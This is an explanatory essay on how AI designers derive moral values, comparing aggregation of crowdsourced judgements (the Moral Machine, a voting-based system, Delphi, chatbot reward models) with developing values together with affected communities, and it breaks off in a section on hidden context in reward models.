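# Aggregating Everyday Moral Judgements or Developing Values with Communities in AI Design

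## What does it mean to extract ethics from everyday practice?

An AI system that answers, advises or acts for people has to treat some conduct as acceptable and some as not, and its designers have to get that distinction from somewhere. Suppose a care home installs a voice assistant, and a resident's daughter asks it whether her father has been taking his medicine. The assistant can answer her, refuse, or pass the question to a nurse. Whichever it does, somebody has made a small moral choice about privacy and family, perhaps without noticing. *Participatory AI* (2025), which argues for a Scandinavian style of AI design, draws on research on values in design to make the general point that every technology encodes particular priorities, and that in AI, claims of objectivity hide them.

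Extracting ethics from everyday practice is partly an engineering problem. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, uses "ethics in AI" to mean the study of how to build a system whose internal parts reflect given ethical commitments. These parts are the training data, the learning procedure and the resulting model. Engineers can alter each of them, but they cannot get the commitments themselves from any of them. Ratti mentions the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. One side accused the other of measuring discrimination by the wrong notion of fairness, and no one could settle by arithmetic alone which notion was right.

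In a "top-down" approach, as *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) describes it, designers begin with a principle from moral philosophy, such as the golden rule, utilitarianism or Kant's theory of duty. In a "bottom-up" approach, they start from what people judge or do. In *Where Can We Find an Ethics for Scale?*, Dull, Ntavelou Baum and Hughes (2020) favour going bottom-up because choosing one moral theory over another still leaves open how to resolve an actual dilemma, and the people affected by the decision have no say in which theory is chosen. But people's moralities differ, so bottom-up designers still need a fair way to decide among them.

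### From people's ethics to a system's behaviour

The quickest way to extract ethics from everyday practice is to ask many people for their judgements and combine the answers. Elicitation means obtaining a person's judgement, for example through a forced choice, a rating or an interview. Aggregation means combining many judgements into one result by a rule such as voting or averaging. For the care home, the designers might describe the daughter's question to ten thousand people online, ask each of them to choose between answering, refusing and calling a nurse, and program whatever most of them chose. The Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and Delphi, a language model that learned from crowd workers' moral judgements, both take this approach. It costs little per respondent, and outsiders can check how the answers became the result. However,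 *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that each respondent reports only a personal preference, and the designers then turn the combined preferences into a rule for everybody.

Designers can instead send a trained observer to find out how people behave. Dull and his co-authors, who work at the consultancy ReD Associates, call their version "grounded ethics" and build it on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of moral facts. These are the standards that people in a society live by, and an observer can detect them through sanctions, the social consequences of breaking them. Dull and his co-authors compare this to driving, where a person who has learned the traffic laws does not yet know everything about what is acceptable. In the care home, an ethnographer, a researcher who studies people by spending long periods among them, might spend some weeks on the ward. She might notice that the nurses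 tell certain relatives things at the door that they keep from others, and that colleagues speak sharply to a nurse who misjudges this. The ethnographer then writes an account of the practice, and the designers build from it.

Another approach is to work out the values together with the people the system will affect. It comes from participatory design, a tradition in which those people share in deciding what the system should be. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) contrasts this approach with the assumption that designers can source essential values from human feedback or codify them as universal principles. It describes aligning an AI system as managing several perspectives on what the system should be, some of which may contradict each other. Residents, relatives and nurses would try out an early version of the assistant and argue about the daughter's question. Their argument is deliberation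 if they exchange reasons and may change their minds before they decide. They might reach an answer that nobody had brought to the meeting, such as having each resident name in advance who may know what and review the list every few months. Value development is a joint process like this, in which participants voice, question, revise and apply values, whereas in a survey they would report fixed ones.

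These approaches can be combined in one project. *Crowdsourcing a Moral Machine in a Pluralistic World* explores ways to use crowdsourced answers as a starting point for public deliberation. Conversely, a participatory workshop may be little more than a survey. *Lost in Translation* (2026) warns of "participatory extraction", which happens when a project includes communities only as sources of data, or consults them without giving them a veto.

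The term "extraction" comes from critics. The anthropologist Sarah Pink, in her chapter "Extractivist Ethics" in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), adapts it from scholars who object to describing data as a resource that companies can mine. She calls an approach to ethics extractivist when its proponents "seek to identify and capture human ethics values and invest them in machines", hoping that people will then trust the machines. She objects partly to the motive, because she thinks captured ethics helps create markets for the technology. Apart from the motive, extraction means treating ethics as already present in people's answers or conduct and recovering it from them as data. A public hospital with nothing to sell could do this, and so could an ethnographer who treats a ward's moral facts as already there for her to discover, so extraction is a wider category than aggregation.

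### Four distinctions

A man notices that his neighbour, recently widowed, has left her bins on the pavement for a week. He brings them in and does not mention it to her. He has dealt with a question about what he owes her, and about her pride, without consulting a principle. A moral theorist would look for a general principle that makes his act right and covers other acts as well. The man was exercising everyday ethics, the judgements, habits and ways of treating one another by which people handle right and wrong in ordinary life. Pink defines it more narrowly, as ethics "lived out in and contingent on the circumstances of everyday life". That wording makes contingency part of the term's meaning, whereas the broader definition leaves open whether everyday ethics is contingent, and how far.

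Descriptive claims are about what people think is right, and normative claims are about what is right or what somebody ought to do. "Most drivers on this road think that 40 is fine in a 30 zone" is a descriptive claim that a roadside survey could confirm. "It is fine to do 40 there" is a normative claim, and it may be false no matter how many drivers agree with it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends that designers keep the two apart, so that they do not go from describing a population's judgements to endorsing them as the target for a system. This applies to ethnographic research as much as to polling.

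A preference ranks one option over another, and a value is a consideration that a person treats as a reason for such rankings. Suppose two friends in a restaurant both order the lentils instead of the beef, one because she objects to killing animals, the other because he is short of money until Friday. Their orders may differ next week, once he has money again. Preferences bundle values together with other signals, according to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), and a ranking alone doesn't show its justification or social meaning. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), preferences also depend on how a person currently understands the options, while values are supposed to be what the person really cares about.

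Much current AI training records only people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies and the training pushes the model towards the ones they favour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as a decision by developers to substitute preferences for values. The substitution looks harmless if one assumes that preferences adequately represent human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) include this assumption in what they call the "preferentist" approach, which also assumes that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that a system aligned with those preferences will be safe. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The people who rated its replies had to consider whether each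 was helpful, honest and harmless. The developers then collapsed the ratings into a single reward signal, which would have treated a deep moral objection and a mild dislike of the tone in the same way.

The critics' main terms are "situated" and "contingent", which writers often use as a pair. A judgement is situated when it gets its meaning and weight from a particular setting, with its relationships and history. Dull and colleagues give the example of privacy. People who hand over a home address without concern may be furious when a smart speaker beeps during a private conversation at home. Somebody who knows only that they "value privacy" could not predict both reactions. A judgement is contingent when it depends on circumstances and history, so that it could have been different and may change. For this, Dull and colleagues give the example of strangers on the internet. People once thought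 of them as dangerous, but millions now meet them through dating apps.

A moral judgement can be situated without being contingent, or the reverse. A toast that one village has given at weddings for three hundred years, and that means nothing elsewhere, is situated but very stable. The change in attitudes towards strangers online happened in a great many places, so it was contingent but not very local. The two properties cause different problems for a designer with a questionnaire. If judgements are situated, a question that leaves out the setting may get a useless answer, and if they are contingent, a good answer may go out of date. Disagreement is a separate matter. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) illustrates the situated character of ethical intuition with the remark that what is fair to some people may seem unfair to others, but a survey can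 record that kind of difference group by group.

### One argument, three claims

Pink's chapter criticises the Moral Machine for trying to extract ethics by aggregating individual responses. She argues that such attempts inevitably fail to produce ethics that align with ethics in the everyday, because they are extractive. "We cannot mine ..." she writes. "Rather we have to get in there with them." By this she means collaborating with life as it goes on, in the places where it happens. Her argument contains three claims, and somebody could accept one and reject the others.

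The argument for developing values with communities starts from the claim that combining individual answers misrepresents the everyday ethics of the people who gave them. The reason given is that everyday ethics is situated and contingent, so an answer loses its meaning when a researcher takes it out of its setting or keeps it too long. The conclusion is that designers must develop values with the community. In Pink's version, the work should also be place-based, meaning that designers do it in one locality and treat its residents, institutions and history as part of the work.

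Aggregation could misrepresent everyday ethics for reasons unrelated to how situated or contingent those ethics are. Most of the ten thousand people who answered the care-home question might have been in their twenties, or the form might have had no box for "ask the father". The rule for combining answers can also distort the result. If 40 per cent of respondents chose answering the daughter, 35 per cent refusing and 25 per cent calling a nurse, a designer who programs the most popular option builds in something that 60 per cent did not choose. Designers might be able to fix each of these faults with a better sample, form or rule, without leaving their desks. Everyday ethics could also be thoroughly situated and aggregation might still represent it adequately, provided that the questions describe the setting fully enough and the researchers repeat them often enough.

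The demand that the community must take part also does not follow from the explanation that ethics is "situated and contingent". Even if what the nurses say at the door makes sense only on that ward and will have changed in five years, an ethnographer who stayed long enough might still learn it, brief the designers and come back later to revise her account, without a single resident attending a design meeting. A critic therefore needs a further premise, which could be that outsiders cannot learn such things well enough, or that the values take shape only while the participants work them out, so an outsider has nothing finished to learn.

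Another possible reason for the demand is that people are entitled to a say in what affects them, which would hold even if aggregation represented everyday ethics perfectly. A landlord might be able to predict exactly which colour his tenants would vote to paint the stairwell, but if they have a right to choose, he wrongs them by painting it that colour without asking. *Lost in Translation* partly makes this kind of complaint. It objects to consultation without a veto because local people supply the knowledge but gain no authority over the system, and a more accurate survey would not give them that authority.

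## How are people's moral judgements collected and combined?

In the care-home example, ten thousand people answered one question about one daughter, and the designers programmed the most popular answer. Real systems will encounter far more situations than a questionnaire can cover, so their designers ask people about a sample of situations and fit a statistical model to the answers to predict what people would have said about the rest. The Moral Machine, Delphi and the models that train chatbots differ in when they combine many people's answers into one, and in what remains of a disagreement afterwards.

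### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, showed visitors two possible outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred and could give no other answer, a format called forced choice. In one scenario, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues counted 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

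The scenarios varied nine factors. Six concerned who the characters were and how many there were: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Visitors judged thirteen crashes per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested each of the first six factors twice while the other three factors varied at random. The site drew these twelve from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same crash twice.

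Because the scenes vary at random, researchers can separate the factors afterwards. A visitor who spares a girl in one crash may do so because she is young, because she is female or because she is crossing legally. Over millions of crashes these factors appear in different combinations, so Awad and his co-authors could estimate the effect of each one with conjoint analysis, a method from survey research. For each factor, the method gives the difference between the probability that visitors spare one kind of character and the probability that they spare the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the young about three times in four, since one side or the other always survives.

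The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The preference for the young conflicts with the 2017 advice of a German government commission on automated driving, which ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age.

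Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each, and grouped those with similar preferences into three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and many European countries, the "Eastern" one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" one contains Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, and the preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and they strongly favoured women and the fit. All three clusters weakly favoured pedestrians over passengers and moderately favoured people who were obeying the law.

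Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally, and those from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers. These correlations are some evidence that people took the scenarios at least somewhat seriously. But the respondents were self-selected, and Awad and his co-authors describe them as probably close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" with an interest in driverless cars. They warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what a society prefers. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, since respondents knew exactly who would die.

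The experiment produced average preferences for the world and for each country, but these do not determine what a car should do in a particular crash.

### From a survey to a voting system

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people made on the Moral Machine website, an average of about fourteen each. The system builds a separate model of each person, merges the models into one, and uses the merged model to choose between any outcomes a car might face.

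The system describes each outcome, x, by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women or dogs it involves and whether the people are passengers. Voter i gets a matching list of 23 weights, βᵢ, one for each number. Multiplying the weights by the numbers and adding up gives the utility of the outcome for that voter, in other words how acceptable she finds it. This utility is linear: a second elderly woman counts for exactly as much as the first. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random noise, and the probability that the voter prefers x to another outcome, z, is then

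P(voter i chooses x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two outcomes have equal utility, the voter has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either. If one outcome's utility is higher by 1, the chance of choosing it is 84 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 98 per cent. For each voter, the program searches for the weights that make her clicks most probable.

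The next step is simple averaging. With n voters, the merged weights are

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ) / n

and the system picks whichever outcome has the highest value of β̄ · x. Noothigattu and his co-authors do the averaging in advance because a car in an emergency has a split second to act and can't consult a million models.

Suppose that only two features matter, the number of adults and the number of children the car kills. Anna and Ben give every death a weight of −1. Clara gives an adult's death −1 and a child's −3. The average weights are −1 for an adult's death and about −1.67 for a child's. If the car must kill either three adults or two children, the merged scores are −3 and about −3.33, so the system chooses to kill the three adults because Clara weighted children so heavily. Anna and Ben would each probably have chosen to kill the two children, since fewer people would die, and they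 would have won a majority vote.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice among many voting rules doesn't matter once people's judgements have been merged into one model. The option with the highest merged score wins, or ties for the win, under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse for gaining support. These rules include a simple count of first choices and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. But the theorem doesn't cover the merging itself, and Anna and Ben lost at that step, when the system averaged their weights with Clara's.

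On 3,000 test dilemmas, the paper compared the merged model's choice with the result of a Borda count over the individual voters' models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten, so conflicts like Clara's seem to be rare in this data.

These percentages compare one model with other models, not with the voters themselves, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would have voted on the test dilemmas. A simulation with invented voters gives some idea of the possible error. The fitted models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons from each voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100. The real voters had supplied about 14 each. Noothigattu and his co-authors expect much of the noise to cancel out in the averaging. They would use the system only when every technical and legal way out of a dilemma has failed.

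Later work went in two directions, one of which was to use fewer and better-informed voters. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

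The other direction was to reconsider how the models should vote. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) keeps the scheme of learning, summarising and aggregating, and studies possible aggregation rules. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) leaves out the merged model because of concerns about fairness. It builds one preference model for each country in the Moral Machine data and has the models vote in each of 100 rounds, with 100 options per round. A proportional rule is meant to let a minority win some decisions in a long series, when it could lose all of them under averaged weights.

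### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, judges everyday situations, whereas the Moral Machine covered emergencies that few drivers ever face. When a user types "ignoring a phone call from my friend", Delphi replies that it's rude, but if she adds that she and the friend have just had a fight, it replies that ignoring the call is acceptable.

To train it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. They put no new question to anyone for this. They took existing datasets in which crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, had done several different jobs:

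- For Social Chemistry, workers read situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. They then wrote rules of thumb, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5am.
- For Moral Stories, they wrote a moral and an immoral way for a character to act in the same situation.
- The part of a dataset called ETHICS that went into the Norm Bank consists of short everyday scenarios. Its makers had deliberately avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing.
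- For the Social Bias Inference Corpus, workers marked online posts for offensiveness. The Norm Bank turns these into judgements that posting such things is bad.

A fifth dataset, Scruples, supplied a small number of comparisons between two situations.

People made far fewer judgements than the Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples, because a single rule of thumb from Social Chemistry could produce six examples. The action in the rule appeared by itself and as a question, then in both forms again with its original situation attached. The whole rule also appeared as a statement to accept, and its opposite as a statement to reject. In this way, 292,000 rules of thumb became about 1.45 million of the examples.

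Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It had already learned to answer common-sense questions before Jiang and her co-authors trained it on the Norm Bank, mainly through two tasks. In the free-form task, the model receives a situation, classifies the action as good, bad or discretionary (up to the person), and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no task, it receives a moral statement and agrees or disagrees.

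Delphi combines the workers' judgements during training, which rewards the model for reproducing their labels. There is no vote at any stage. If most of the workers who wrote about skipping work called it wrong and a few called it fine, "wrong" becomes the more probable output, and a user who asks will see only that. Delphi has a single model from the start, whereas Noothigattu's system keeps a model of each voter until it averages them, so a researcher could look for the people who disagreed.

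Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8 per cent accurate overall on examples not used to train it. When classifying actions as good, bad or discretionary, it matched the workers' label 80.4 per cent of the time, or 93.5 per cent when good and discretionary counted as one category. On yes/no statements it reached 98.0 per cent. The researchers also showed Delphi's written answers to groups of three new crowdworkers, and a majority found them plausible in 91.2 per cent of free-form cases and 94.3 per cent of yes/no cases. The overall figure equals the average of these last two, so it seems to measure how often other crowdworkers would accept Delphi's answer. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, scored 60.2 per cent with no examples to imitate and 82.8 per cent with thirty.

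According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and objected only when the amount was $15 billion. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. Jiang and her co-authors maintain that Delphi describes people's judgements and doesn't prescribe any. There is a separate dispute about whether its answers could carry any authority.

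The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared four years later and describes the system more narrowly, as one that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States. It adds that the crowdworkers were mainly educated and white, and that Delphi has limited cultural awareness. It also reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 79.5 per cent when given no examples, still below Delphi, but the test was made from the same collection that Delphi had trained on. By 2025, other researchers had used Delphi in larger systems, for example to steer software agents in interactive stories towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue.

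### Reward models for chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots, also starts from choices between two options, which are replies to the same request. For example, a user might ask for help with a letter to a landlord who is late with a repair, and a rater chooses between a blunt reply and a conciliatory one. The record contains the request, the reply she chose and the reply she rejected, but usually not her reasons.

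The developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts that raters will split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that 73 per cent will prefer A, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula is closely related to the one for the Moral Machine voters. Noothigattu and his co-authors also prove their theorem for the Plackett-Luce model, a model of whole rankings that reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two options.

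Unlike the voting system, the standard reward model has no separate weights for each rater. It pools everybody's choices as if they came from one person who is sometimes inconsistent. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the conciliatory letter to the other one, the best-fitting scores differ by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. As with InstructGPT's ratings, this gap doesn't reflect how strongly anybody felt. Clara would have been outvoted in a reward model, whereas she could outweigh Anna and Ben in the voting system because it had estimated from her other choices how much children mattered to her.

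The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The conciliatory letter scores higher whoever asks for it, so the training pushes the chatbot towards conciliatory letters for all users, including those who agree with the 30. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a separate reward model, but *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* points out that it still learns from datasets of preferences.

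Raters use principles written by developers as well as their own taste. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to consider three such principles. The principles guide what raters look for, but raters still decide what a principle requires in a particular case, such as whether a blunt letter is more helpful than a polite one. A language model can also act as the rater. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares replies against a written list of principles, and its choices replace some of the human ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes a wider shift among researchers to synthetic data and models as judges, because human raters are slow and expensive. Where researchers make this shift, the public contributes less and more depends on whoever wrote the list.

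The same review covered 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Even so, 90 per cent treated values as measurable, and 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them. Ninety-one per cent did not identify any particular group of people whose values the system should follow. One exception was the InstructGPT paper, which acknowledged that its model had been fitted to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Only 29 of the papers reported the number of raters, which was generally below 100.

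According to the review, 53 per cent of the papers also treated values as static, which matters for the criticism that aggregation ignores contingency. This figure is much less reliable than the others, because the two people who coded each paper agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent on whether values are measurable. The sample also leans towards preference-based methods, because it was drawn from work that cited four well-known articles, most of them about learning from human preferences or feedback. The review is therefore good evidence about that line of research, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

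### What designers hope to gain

One attraction of crowdsourcing is scale. Awad and his co-authors point out that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and testing nine factors in each would be close to impossible. They achieved most of this with a website that people enjoyed and shared. Scale also adds variety, since no panel of experts would have thought to judge many of the situations in the Norm Bank.

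Designers also want the public to have some influence. Awad and his co-authors argue that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle the principles for self-driving cars alone, partly for a practical reason. If citizens reject how the cars behave, they won't buy them or tolerate them on the roads, however good the ethicists' arguments are. This is a reason to find out what the public thinks, but not to do whatever it says. Awad and his co-authors accept this, writing that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy.

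Finally, designers hope to depend less on a few people's moral opinions, including their own. Noothigattu and his co-authors observe that ethicists have debated the correct principles for centuries without agreeing. They also cite an argument that combined judgements might be morally better than any individual's, because other people's answers outweigh one person's unusual mistakes. That works if people make different mistakes. If most of them share a prejudice, adding more people makes the result look more reliable without correcting it. Jiang and colleagues call shared prejudice among crowdworkers a crucial limitation of their own method, and would add top-down principles of justice to address it.

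They also say that learning from many people's judgements reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgement, while conceding that some value-laden choices were inevitable. Researchers make those choices when they decide what to ask. The Moral Machine researchers made social status one of the nine factors, so visitors could favour an executive over a homeless man, but visitors could not favour their own children because the scenarios left out any relationship between them and the people in the road.

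## Do the combined answers represent everyday ethics?

Some visitors to the Moral Machine may have thought that a car should ignore people's sex and social status, but the forced choice didn't let them say so. If the combined result misrepresents these visitors, it is because their individual answers already did, and a better voting rule would not help. In other cases, everyone answers accurately and the error arises when a designer combines the answers.

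### What a single answer records

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected to forced choice. When they changed the task to let people ask for equal treatment, most wanted the car to ignore gender, age and status.

Both results could come from the same population. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 want the car to treat women and men alike, and the other 20 want it to spare women. If the researchers force a choice, the 80 have no reason to prefer either option and split evenly, 40 and 40, while the other 20 all choose to spare the woman. The researchers then report that people favour women by 60 to 40, although 80 of the 100 would have agreed with the German commission that ruled out such distinctions.

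Defenders of forced choice can answer that a car without brakes will hit somebody, so "treat them equally" has to become some actual behaviour, such as staying in lane or choosing at random. They can add that the option gives respondents a respectable way to avoid a hard question. But a person may sincerely prefer staying in lane, and the original data cannot show how many visitors did.

Another possibility is that people answer the same question differently on different days. Researchers who elicit moral judgements for AI systems almost always ask each person once, so they would not notice this. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested it by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a decision that hospitals really face. In the larger of their two studies, they described each patient by the years of life the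 transplant would add, the number of elderly dependants, the time already spent waiting, the hours the patient could work afterwards, and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognise.

The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. They defined stability as how often a person picked their usual choice for a given pair. Somebody who chose patient A 17 times out of 20 would be 85 per cent stable, while tossing a coin each time would give about 59 per cent on average. Average stability was at least 99 per cent for three easy pairs, on which nearly all participants agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent for three pairs that divided them. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer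 every time for all six pairs. Answers were more stable in the smaller study, which had 19 people and simpler patient profiles, but two of the three pairs that the researchers had meant to be controversial were not.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the divisive pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over answers that matched it. On one pair, for example, they averaged 13.7 seconds against 9.1. They could also take back a choice before confirming it, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time. They wavered more when a pair was close by their own standards, which the researchers estimated by fitting a model to each person's choices and comparing the two patients' scores. Someone who wavers on a close pair may be indifferent between the patients, in which case her attitude is stable even though her answers change. But as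 Boerstler and colleagues remark, the choice still matters to the patients. Designers also most need reliable answers in close cases, because those answers show where a person's judgement switches from one patient to the other.

These changes damage the combined result only if they don't cancel out. On one divisive pair, 52.9 per cent of choices went to patient A, and Boerstler and colleagues doubt that anyone could confidently call A the winner when individuals waver this much. Random wavering would matter much less with a million respondents, but changes with a shared cause would be harder to average out. If a news story about transplants moved everybody in the same direction for a week, a larger sample would only measure that week's opinion more precisely. The study does not show how often this happens, because it tracked individuals and did not test whether the group's overall verdict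 changed.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The gap is surprisingly small, but it probably understates how consistent each person is, because each same-person model used only one session, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even the models of an artificial participant that followed one fixed rule agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time.

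All the participants came from an online recruitment site, the samples were small and concentrated in the United States, and nobody had anything at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might waver less, or over different things. The fact that participants wavered over close cases during two weeks shows that one answer to a hard question is weak evidence of what a person thinks, but it doesn't show that morality is contingent in the critics' sense.

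An overlapping team interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 and asked them to explain such decisions (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Ten of them treated some feature of a patient in a way that a simple weighted sum cannot express, such as counting it only beyond a threshold. Suppose a man thinks that a patient's drinking matters only above four drinks a day. A linear model has to subtract the same amount for every drink, so it penalises a patient who has one a day, which the man never intended. Other participants ignored most of the features to make the decision manageable, or awarded points for favourable ones.

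Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Keswani and colleagues interpret the changes of opinion as learning, in which people work out what they think as they consider the cases. The interview may have encouraged this, since people start to reflect when they have to explain themselves. Either way, a method that assumes people's preferences are already settled will record whatever view they have reached so far.

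Twenty interviews cannot establish how common any of this is or how much it harms prediction. In the larger kidney study, flexible models that can represent thresholds predicted about 89 per cent of a person's choices. A model may predict most of somebody's answers to further questions of the same kind, even if its method differs from the person's reasoning. That might be enough for a designer who only wants to know which patient people would choose, but a hospital that has to explain the decision to the patient who was not chosen also needs the reasons. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with considerable human oversight.

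### What happens when designers combine the answers

Suppose instead that everybody answers accurately and never wavers. The care home is considering a system that can alert the resident's daughter when he misses his medicine. Its designers describe an alert by two numbers, a safety gain of 1 and a privacy loss of 1, and find out how much weight a hundred people give to each. Sixty people weigh safety at +3 and privacy at −1, so the alert scores +2 with them. Forty weigh safety at +1 and privacy at −4, so it scores −3. The average is

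(60 × 2 + 40 × (−3)) / 100 = 0

The merged model rates sending the alert and staying silent equally, although none of the hundred people does. If the designers use a majority vote instead, the system always sends the alert and the forty who object never get their way. Yet they object more strongly than the sixty approve, assuming a point means the same to everyone.

Now suppose the forty would accept the alert if the resident had agreed to it beforehand. The case description doesn't say whether anyone asked him, and the forty assumed nobody had, so they gave privacy heavy weight. If he had agreed, all hundred people would send the alert. The designers thought people disagreed about how much privacy matters, but the forty were objecting to the lack of consent. Averaging and voting both miss this because none of the answers mentions consent.

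The average was 0 because the forty used large numbers. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined what averaging does to a minority when using larger numbers gives a person no extra influence. They treat each person's weights as an arrow whose direction shows the relative importance that person gives to different things, and they make every arrow the same length. Clara, who outweighed Anna and Ben in the earlier example, would then have lost to them.

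Their model population consists of a majority and a minority, and the members of each group all share the same weights. Cases are spread evenly in every direction. Of the cases on which the groups disagree, the minority wins this share:

(angle between the majority's arrow and the merged arrow) / (angle between the majority's arrow and the minority's arrow)

A minority's share of the disputed cases shrinks as the two groups disagree more. If the minority is 30 per cent and the groups' arrows are 30 degrees apart, the formula gives it 29.6 per cent of the disputed cases, which is almost proportional. Its share falls to 25.8 per cent at 90 degrees and only 12.5 per cent at 150 degrees, because arrows that point in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel, and what remains points the majority's way.

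If people misreport their weights, the minority may do worse still. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate so that the merged arrow points exactly where the majority wants. Whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such outcome exists when the groups are close in size and almost opposed. Misreporting seems a remote danger for the Moral Machine, whose visitors had little to gain by lying, but it is more serious for a system whose users know that their ratings will change how it treats them.

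The result for honest voters comes from an idealised population. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would persist if people within each group differed, but they don't measure its size in real data. Noothigattu and colleagues found that their merged model agreed closely with a Borda count, but this isn't reassuring, because a Borda count can also leave a minority with very little. If designers give more weight to people who report stronger feelings, people have a reason to exaggerate, but if they don't, forty people with a serious objection count the same as forty with a mild one.

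### Hidden context and the Borda count

Reward models for chatbots follow another rule, which their developers may not have realised they were choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is not part of the model's input. Examples are the rater's identity, the day of the week if it affects her mood, and the criterion she had in mind. A dataset published by Anthropic combines comparisons that raters made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness, and a model trained on both is not given the criterion used for each.

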